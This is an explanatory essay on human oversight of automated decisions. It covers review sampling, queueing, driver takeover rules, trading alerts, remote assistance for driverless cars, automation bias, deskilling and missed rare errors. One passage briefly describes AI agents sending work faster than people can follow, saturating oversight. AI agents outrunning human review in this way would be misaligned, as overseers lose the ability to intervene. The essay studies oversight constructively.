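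Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. The tax records showed income for the whole year, which the scheme often spread evenly across fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, averaging would show an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had truthfully reported nothing. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have had to obtain payslips and compare them with each claim.

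Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. Such a target limits the time per case even without an explicit time limit, because a reviewer who stops to collect payslips falls behind.

More time would have helped individual claimants but wouldn't have made the scheme lawful. In November 2019, Australia's Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging invalid. A reviewer who carefully followed the official method would still have sent out debts with no proper legal basis.

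### Checking a sample

If the benefits office can't hire ten more reviewers, it can openly review a random sample of files instead of pretending to review them all. Assuming reviewers judge the files correctly, one day's sample of 288 files would place the system's overall error rate between roughly 1% and 5%, and a week's sample would narrow that to between about 2% and 4%.

It does much less for the people concerned. About 21 wrong decisions would be among the 712 files that nobody reads each day.

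The office can do better by choosing which files to read. The EDPS recommends more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system is less confident. Suppose 250 of the day's decisions are refusals, and these include 20 of the 30 errors. Reviewing every refusal takes 1,250 minutes, which leaves time for 38 approvals. The reviewers see all 20 wrongful refusals, compared with about 6 in a random sample. But they check few approvals, so people whom the system has wrongly approved may have to pay the money back later.

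Random sampling works especially poorly for small groups. If 20 of the day's claims come from seasonal workers and the system gets 6 of them wrong, a random sample would include about 6 of the 20 claims and perhaps 2 of the errors, which a manager could easily put down to chance. Reviewing all 20 would take only 100 minutes and make the pattern hard to miss. The EDPS therefore asks for samples that can reveal differences between groups.

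An algorithm can also choose which cases to escalate, but it may miss errors in the decisions it is most confident about, so some random checks are still useful.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) doesn't count ad hoc spot checks as meaningful human involvement. Claimants whose cases weren't picked for a spot check therefore keep the right to contest a significant decision about them and obtain human intervention.

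The office can do more for these people by using each error in the sample to look for others like it. If a reviewer finds that the system has mistaken back wages for monthly income, the office can search its past refusals for similar payments and reopen them. Otherwise, of two claimants with identical payslips, only the one whose file happened to be picked for review gets the money. The search takes reviewers' time, so the office has to allow for it within the day's 1,440 minutes.

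### Why waits grow when reviewers are busy

Even if there are enough minutes in the day for every case, some cases will have to wait, because they don't arrive at even intervals. The simplest queueing formula describes one reviewer who takes cases in the order they arrive. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that the time each one takes varies widely around an average:

average wait = average time per case × u ÷ (1 − u)

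Here *u* is the share of working time the reviewer is busy. If she is busy 80% of the time, *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so a five-minute task waits 20 minutes on average before she starts it.

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait for a five-minute task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

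Waits grow so steeply because a reviewer can clear a backlog only in her spare time. At 80% utilization she has 12 spare minutes an hour and clears a half-hour backlog in about two and a half hours. At 95% she has three spare minutes an hour, and the same backlog takes about ten hours. At 100% or more she never reliably catches up, and in theory the queue grows without limit.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If every task took exactly five minutes, the average waits would be half as long. Sharing a queue shortens waits even more. With four reviewers taking cases from one list, the average wait falls to about 4 minutes at 80% use and 22 minutes at 95%. In both cases, waits still rise steeply as reviewers approach full use.

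A manager may therefore see waste in a reviewer who is idle for a fifth of the day, even though that idle time keeps the queue short. A 95-minute wait hardly matters for most benefit claims, but it is serious if a driverless car has stopped in front of a fire engine.

Similar problems could arise when AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, send each other work faster than people can follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among its failures of concern. Adding reviewers may not help much if the agents can also make more requests, so the deployer may have to limit how fast the agents work.

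### Lane-keeping systems and available drivers

Some sector rules specify availability in seconds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with opposing traffic physically separated. The driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. The figures below come from the text that took effect in January 2023. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation and later amendments up to 2026.

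The car has to monitor whether the driver is available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability within the last 30 seconds. These can include blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. The manufacturer has to justify its choice of signs with evidence, which an inspection body then assesses.

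If the signs stop, this sequence follows:

1. The car immediately gives a distinctive warning.
2. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a "transition demand", a signal telling the driver to take over. It must do so sooner if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
3. The car keeps driving during the demand. Within four seconds it must intensify the signal and, if it is moving, add a warning that the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
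4. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in the safest place it can reach.

The car normally can't begin this manoeuvre until at least ten seconds after the transition demand. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in that time. If there is a severe failure, the car can begin at once.

Unlike most deadlines, the ten seconds guarantee the driver a minimum amount of time. When the need to hand over is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must also give the demand early enough that it can stop before the exit if nobody responds.

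A driver can count as available under this regulation without paying attention to the road, for example by blinking and moving enough while watching a film on the dashboard screen. The car must switch off the film when it issues the demand to take over, and the regulation separately tests attentiveness by where the driver is looking or facing. Ten seconds may be enough time to grab the wheel, but not always enough to work out why the car issued the demand.

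The regulation doesn't depend entirely on the driver, though, because the car must stop if nobody takes over. A benefits office could apply the same principle by continuing a claimant's existing payments until a reviewer has opened the file. The office would overpay some claimants, but a wrongful refusal would no longer take effect because a reviewer was absent.

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted broader provisions for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

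### Algorithmic trading and five-second alerts

A person can't review each order when trading software sends hundreds a second. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) instead requires financial firms to monitor their trading algorithms in real time whenever the algorithms are sending orders. As originally adopted, it requires monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function. The risk control staff must not be subordinate to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions.

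The regulation also requires that regulators and trading venues have access to the monitoring staff at all times, and that the firm periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours. Elena's office could similarly ring reviewers without notice to check that those on the rota answer.

Monitoring software must generate an alert within five seconds of the event. A parallel rule for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, says that alerts need to be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective. The five-second limit applies only to the software. The firm must have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline.

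Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 200 orders a second. It could send 1,000 before the alert appears and another 12,000 if the trader takes a minute to react. This kind of review can't prevent the first bad order, but it can limit how many follow. The European Commission's regulation therefore also requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It can't cancel orders that have already been executed, so the firm may still suffer large losses if a reviewer stops the algorithm a minute late.

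### Remote staff for driverless cars

A driverless taxi that gets stuck may need help from a worker in a remote centre. Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper on these workers by the law professor Matthew Wansley. They typically give the car information and advice, though some can steer and brake it in real time. Wansley warns that the connection can lag or drop out, workers can misread a situation or get tired, and a surge in requests can overwhelm the system.

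The queueing formula assumes that cases arrive independently, which isn't true in a surge. In December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo taxis stopped on the roads, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The cars eventually completed their trips, and Waymo has since updated its software to handle such blackouts better.

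Suppose a company runs 100 cars, and each needs two minutes of help from a remote worker once an hour. Twenty workers would be busy 17% of the time, and five would be busy 67% of the time. Either number would probably be enough on an ordinary day. But if a power cut stopped all 100 cars at once, the last car would wait 8 minutes before one of the twenty workers could start helping it, or 38 minutes if there were only five.

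California updated its rules on driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes two time limits:

- The two-way link between a car and emergency crews must have a response time of 30 seconds.
- When officials order vehicles out of an emergency area, the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

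The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. A firefighter who gets an answer within 30 seconds may still wait much longer for the car to move. The city's transport authority complained in 2023 that unplanned stops had blocked lanes for minutes to hours.

The new reporting duties fill part of that gap. The California State Assembly paper explains that companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. They must state how many minutes the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Previously, the regulator learned of these incidents from social media and the news.

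A later law, SB 1246, came closer to regulating the number of staff. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version, *SB 1246*, describes amendments that would have relaxed the required ratio from one remote worker per three cars to one per five, and required technicians to reach an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

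*New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), summarizes the signed law on autonomous vehicles. From July 2028, companies must send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one, track response times and report to the state every quarter. They can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after such a request. The summary doesn't mention a staffing ratio.

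A required ratio of one worker to five cars would have been easy to check and would have left plenty of spare capacity for a power cut. But it would have become wasteful as cars improved, because a company whose cars needed help once a month would have had to employ as many people per car as one whose cars needed help every hour. Wansley prefers to leave companies some flexibility and proposes adversarial audits and emergency simulations to expose unreasonable risks. A regulator could simulate a power cut and time how long the last car waits for help, which would test the company's staffing without setting a required number of workers.

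## Competence and the authority to disagree

A simulated power cut can show whether a remote worker answers in time, but not whether the worker then gives the car the right advice. Giving the right advice requires knowing both the subject and how the system fails. Reviewers with this competence also need the authority to overrule the system.

A reviewer can have competence without the authority to disagree, or the reverse, as two hypothetical cases show. Frances is a senior radiologist who has read breast X-rays for twenty years. Six months ago her hospital bought software that rates each image, and she has never seen it make a mistake. George is a clerk at a benefits office. He has taken a good course on the office's system and knows its usual errors, but his manager makes him explain every decision he overturns and never asks about the ones he approves.

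Both would probably pass a quick inspection under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires competence, training and authority. The hospital could cite Frances's career, and the office could cite George's certificate and the line in his job description that lets him change decisions.

### Experts who follow a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues put 27 radiologists in much the same position as Frances. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, apparently from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

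| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, lists reasons for caution: the researchers simulated the AI, they made it wrong far more often than a real product would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than reading with AI against reading without it. So the study shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

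Experience protected readers better in a later study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. False AI findings cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as clear from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear both with and without AI. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

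An expert can at least inspect a false mark on a scan, but the software leaves no mark on a cancer it misses. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This study was also small, and it deliberately included many errors.

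Frances would not necessarily do better without the software. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. The number of cancers that were diagnosed between screenings did not rise. A system can improve overall results and still lead a reader away from the right answer when the system is wrong.

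Experts can also trust a system too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's predictions and their own judgments as independent evidence. Suppose Frances and the software both flag the same faint shadow. Both are responding to the same image, so their agreement should add less to her confidence than a matching biopsy result would, and twenty years of reading mammograms would not have taught her how much less.

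### Four ways to require competence

A rule can ask for a professional licence, a minimum amount of practice, training on the system, or a good result in a test.

US rules for reading mammograms require both qualifications and continuing practice. A doctor needs a medical licence and specialist training, and must then interpret at least 960 examinations every two years. The NHS has long expected its breast-screening readers to read at least 5,000 cases a year, about ten times the US minimum.

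Reading either minimum number of mammograms would keep Frances in practice but teach her little about the software's errors. Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses a tenth of those cancers. At the UK minimum, Frances would see about 25 cancers a year, including two or three that the software had missed. At the US minimum, she would see two or three cancers a year, and about once every four years she would see one that the software had missed. She would learn from a miss only if she spotted the cancer herself or someone told her about it later, because otherwise the software's result would look correct.

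Reviewers who see one case at a time cannot detect some failures. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors knew how to recognise sepsis, but a doctor treating individual patients could hardly work out the model's miss rate across a hospital. The provider or the deployer has to calculate such figures and pass them on.

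The table applies each type of rule to Frances and George.

| Type of rule | What it checks | Would it expose Frances's gap? | Would it expose George's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Study and exams, usually early in a career | No | No |
| Minimum volume | Recent practice | No | No |
| Training duty | Attendance at a course | Only if the course covers the system's errors | No |
| Performance test | Success on cases with known answers | Yes, if the test includes the system's typical errors | Probably not |

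A performance test is the best of the four for Frances. It can be used to limit people's workloads as well as to admit or exclude them. American laboratories, for example, must base each slide screener's workload limit on how well that person performs. But a test would probably not reveal George's problem. He would do well, because nobody makes him justify each disagreement during a test.

### What to teach a reviewer

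The EDPS recommends that training for reviewers cover at least:

- how the system works, and what it can and can't do
- a sample of real failures, and how to respond to the most common ones
- the steps for approving or rejecting an output
- the tools for correcting the system or taking back control
- the aim of the review, including which kind of error matters most
- criteria for cases that have no single right answer.

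It also calls for adapting the training to what people already know. Frances doesn't need to be taught about breast tissue, but a programmer who joined her team to monitor the software might.

The aim of the review affects what a reviewer should do when in doubt. In the EDPS's examples, a bank that flags a legitimate payment as fraud inconveniences a customer, but a patient may die if a hospital misses her breast cancer. A reviewer at the bank might reasonably release a doubtful payment. Frances should look again at a doubtful image even if the software has cleared it.

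For her, the sample of failures is the most useful item on the list. The EDPS cites research in which people who encountered failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. The benefits office could build a training exercise from 40 old files, ten of which the system got wrong. Reviewers would decide each file before learning the correct answer. Ben, the reviewer who approved a refusal because he didn't know how to treat back wages, could make that mistake in the exercise without any claimant losing money.

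A general course on AI may not keep reviewers from being misled by an AI system's errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For some of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

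Professionals can also lack training on a tool they have used for years. Judges and police officers in Spain's Basque Country use a score that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that they often had too little training to interpret the score, and that some followed it without question. A judge may know the law on protection orders well but not know which kinds of cases the score tends to underestimate.

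### When the right answer is in plain view

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested teachers on a marking task that required almost no subject knowledge. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a mark of 5 out of 10 and gave them a list of which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the correct mark by counting. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers also varied at random whether the 5 supposedly came from a colleague or from an AI system.

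When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.58 points away from the correct mark on average, compared with 1.38 points for those who thought a colleague had given it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points to the error, or 22% of the colleague group's average. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

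The label therefore mattered, but it explains only a small part of the error. Even teachers correcting a colleague's harsh mark of 5 ended up nearly half as far from the right answer as that mark was. People seem to stay close to whatever number they see first, whoever it comes from. Sánchez cites a separate experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

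The effect of the label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between the groups are less certain than the overall effect, but they give an employer a reason not to pick reviewers for their confidence with technology.

It is unclear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers crediting the AI with greater ability. But in their descriptive figures, teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions of the experiment. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a mark, so some answers may have been attempts to justify that mark.

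### Knowing about a bias and following it anyway

Researchers led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct a system they know to be discriminatory. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

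First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' own payment depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a "fair" AI that ignored both.

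The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the first AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants therefore knew how the system failed, and they also had the authority to reject any of its recommendations.

Professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory AI, which strongly preferred men, favoured men and also chose against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

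Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, though, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply approving its recommendations. A recommendation can therefore change a group's overall decisions even if each reviewer often rejects it.

Financial incentives may explain part of the result. Participants had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory models, which predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 92% compared with 85%). Real employers create similar incentives when they reward results. In interviews afterwards, participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Only 13 volunteers were interviewed, so their answers are more useful for explaining the result than for estimating how common this attitude is.

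Participants also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The employer has to provide both. A bank could tell its loan officers to reject any recommendation that would change if the applicant's nationality did, and protect them if the borrower then defaults.

### What it costs to disagree

Suppose George expects nine times as much trouble from wrongly overturning a decision as from wrongly approving one. If he just wants to avoid trouble, he should overrule the system only when he is more than 90% sure it is wrong. He will therefore approve a refusal that he thinks is 80% likely to be wrong, and more training on benefit rules would not change that. If both mistakes caused him equal trouble, the threshold would fall to 50%.

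Managers who block overrides may be under pressure themselves. According to the EDPS, local managers in the Polish employment service who blocked overrides feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An order from those authorities allowing advisers to overrule the algorithm would have achieved little while the authorities still treated each override as a sign of a problem.

People can have extensive expertise but no authority. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

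One of the EDPS's own suggestions, that reviewers might have to explain why they reject an output, could reproduce George's problem. The explanations would help the provider fix the system, but a busy reviewer has a reason to approve if rejecting takes a paragraph when approving takes one click. Sánchez instead supports recording reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations. At the benefits office, that would mean 1,000 explanations a day, most of them probably copied and pasted.

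The EDPS also suggests a measure that needs fewer resources, which is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, where time allows. George would then have to justify changing his mind, and his manager would see any disagreement with the system as a difference of opinion instead of defiance. An auditor could also compare the two records to find out how often he changes his decision to match the system's.

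Laws can protect people who disagree, as the Platform Work Directive does. But its ban on dismissal and other adverse treatment might not cover a manager who only sighs and asks for an explanation. An inspector is more likely to find such pressure by comparing teams. If two teams handle similar files and one overturns 4% of decisions while the other overturns almost none, the inspector should talk to the second team's reviewers without their manager in the room.

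### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

George learned benefit rules by deciding claims himself, before the office bought its system. His successors may never decide a claim from scratch. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated processes. The argument goes as follows:

1. Designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as slow or unreliable.
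2. They can't automate everything. The operator keeps whatever is left, often the hardest parts, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
3. An operator who rarely does the task by hand loses the skill, and finds it harder to recall knowledge that once came quickly.
4. The machine tends to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over demands more skill than normal running ever did.
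5. A more reliable machine gives the operator fewer chances to practise, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge also points out that companies install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because a person can't follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

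That last point applies less to George than to someone running a chemical plant, because George can stop, open the payslip and work out the claim by hand. But he can only do that if he still knows how, so losing practice affects him just as much.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They worry that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the expertise to supervise it. They also cite research in which experienced programmers took shortcuts, such as assuming code was correct because it passed its tests. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how fast skills decline.

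### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A Polish study did try to measure it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in four centres, counting only the procedures they did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

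The study's critics dispute the explanation that doctors had come to depend on the marks. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced the AI. Doctors with nearly twice the work may have looked less carefully. The patients in the two periods may also have differed, since nobody assigned them at random. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts, which makes a problem at a single clinic an unlikely cause.

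A Norwegian trial then followed doctors before, during and after their use of AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish study used a slightly different measure.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
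|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers took it away, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each procedure.

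The Norwegian result weakens the case that a few months with AI makes doctors worse, but doesn't rule it out. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced ones were still learning, and their normal progress could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. On the present evidence, loss of skill is a plausible risk of uncertain size, and a hospital would have to measure its own doctors' skill to know whether it is declining.

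### How long a competence check lasts

Whatever the truth about colonoscopy, checking a reviewer's knowledge of the system only once can't be enough. Frances qualified long before her hospital's software existed. If the provider updates the software next month, it may stop making the errors she has learned to expect and start making others. The same can happen without an update if the hospital begins to serve a different group of patients. Her ability to read a mammogram would probably change much more slowly.

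The two kinds of knowledge therefore need different timetables. A deployer should repeat training on the system's failures whenever the system or its cases change significantly, even if that is twice in a month. A regular interval makes more sense for subject skill. Under the American mammography rule, for example, a doctor who falls below 960 examinations in two years has to read under supervision before working alone again. Canada's directive requires repeat courses at its highest impact level but leaves subject skill to other rules.

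The rule counts examinations and assumes that someone who has read a mammogram has practised finding cancers. That may no longer be true with AI, because Frances could read all 960 with the software's marks already on the screen. Sánchez suggests evaluating regular audits of how well doctors perform without AI, but presents the idea as untested. Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to rotate reviewers and set aside work that preserves the reviewers' skills.

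Frances needs her unaided skill even if the software is always available, because she is there to catch the cancers it misses and has to find those without its help. It matters less that accountants have forgotten long division, because a calculator practically never gets a sum wrong.

Retesting reviewers takes time away from review. If the benefits office gave each of its four reviewers a 40-file test at five minutes a file, the testing would take 800 minutes in total, more than half of one day's combined reviewing time. Testing once a quarter would take less than 1% of their capacity, but testing after every software update could take much more, so it would help the office to ask the provider how often it plans to release updates.

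## Attention: why rare errors are missed

Three separate effects could explain why Carla, the competent and rested reviewer in the earlier example, missed an error after sixty correct files. The table also includes fatigue for comparison.

| Possible cause | Carla would probably have caught the error if... |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | it had come in her first ten minutes |
| Low-prevalence effect | half the files in the pile had been wrong |
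| Automation bias | she had worked out the claim without seeing the system's answer |
| Fatigue | she had been short of sleep and then caught up on it |

The effects can occur together. After sixty correct files, Carla has been checking for a long time, has learned that errors are rare and has good reason to trust the system.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

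Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one every second. They had to report double steps, which occurred 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of movements. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

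This is the vigilance decrement, and it is easier to reverse than fatigue. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove it in Mackworth's experiments. Telling people how well they were doing also worked, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect. A phone call would do much less for David, who was fatigued after sitting up all night with a sick child.

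Psychologists still disagree about what changes during the watch. People might become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they might demand more evidence before they report one. The review finds good support for a change in how much evidence people demand, but the loss of ability is disputed. People may also stop looking for a while, for example while daydreaming, and this can resemble the other two in the data.

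One explanation for the stricter threshold is that people start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. If it is right, part of the decline comes from this learning rather than from the length of the watch itself.

Mackworth's results apply better to reviewers who watch for brief events, such as a person slipping through a passport gate behind someone else, because his double step was also over in a moment. They apply less well to Carla, since a benefits file stays on her screen until she deals with it. The decline in detection also depends on the task. In some experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours and their detection hardly fell, although they missed many signals throughout.

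### The rarer the target, the more people miss it

The low-prevalence effect occurs even when the signal stays in view. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects, with no time limit. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but their underlying ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change significantly. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the published average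 is somewhat too high.

*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from real work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

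The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, so the rarity of cancer wasn't the only difference from the clinic. But they read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, so a shorter session can't explain why they did better. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected to find cancers.

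A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to report errors can miss more of them and still leave fewer wrong decisions overall. In the benefits office example, a reviewer who catches 80% of the 30 wrong decisions and overturns 5% of the right ones leaves about 54 wrong decisions a day. If she starts to demand more evidence and catches only 60% of the wrong decisions, then in the standard signal-detection model, with her ability unchanged, she overturns only about 1.3% of the right ones. She now misses 12 wrong decisions and introduces about 12 new ones, leaving about 24. This is better if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, but worse in cancer screening, where a missed tumour usually does much more harm than an unnecessary follow-up.

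### A better system leaves rarer errors

If the office buys a more accurate system, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. This would happen, for example, if the old system got 10% of decisions wrong, the new one got 1% wrong, and reviewers missed errors at the same rates as the volunteers looking for tools.

| In 1,000 decisions | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
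| Wrong decisions | 100 | 10 |
| Reviewers catch | 84 | 7 |
| Reviewers miss | 16 | 3 |
| Files read for each error caught | 12 | 143 |

Claimants are still better off with the new system, because reviewers miss 3 errors instead of 16. But it would be a mistake to assume that reviewers will go on catching 84% of the system's errors. If the new system later develops a fault, they will review its output with the expectations they formed when it worked.

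Reviewers are also more likely to miss types of error that occur rarely. In a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items, they spotted 92% of appearances by items that turned up more than 1% of the time. The rate was 27% for 30 items that each turned up less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Carla might therefore catch most of the common mistakes about back wages but overlook one that the system makes twice a year.

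The effect is hard to remove by changing how people work. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether each answer was right. Airports do something similar when they project fictional threats into X-ray images, so screeners see threats more often.

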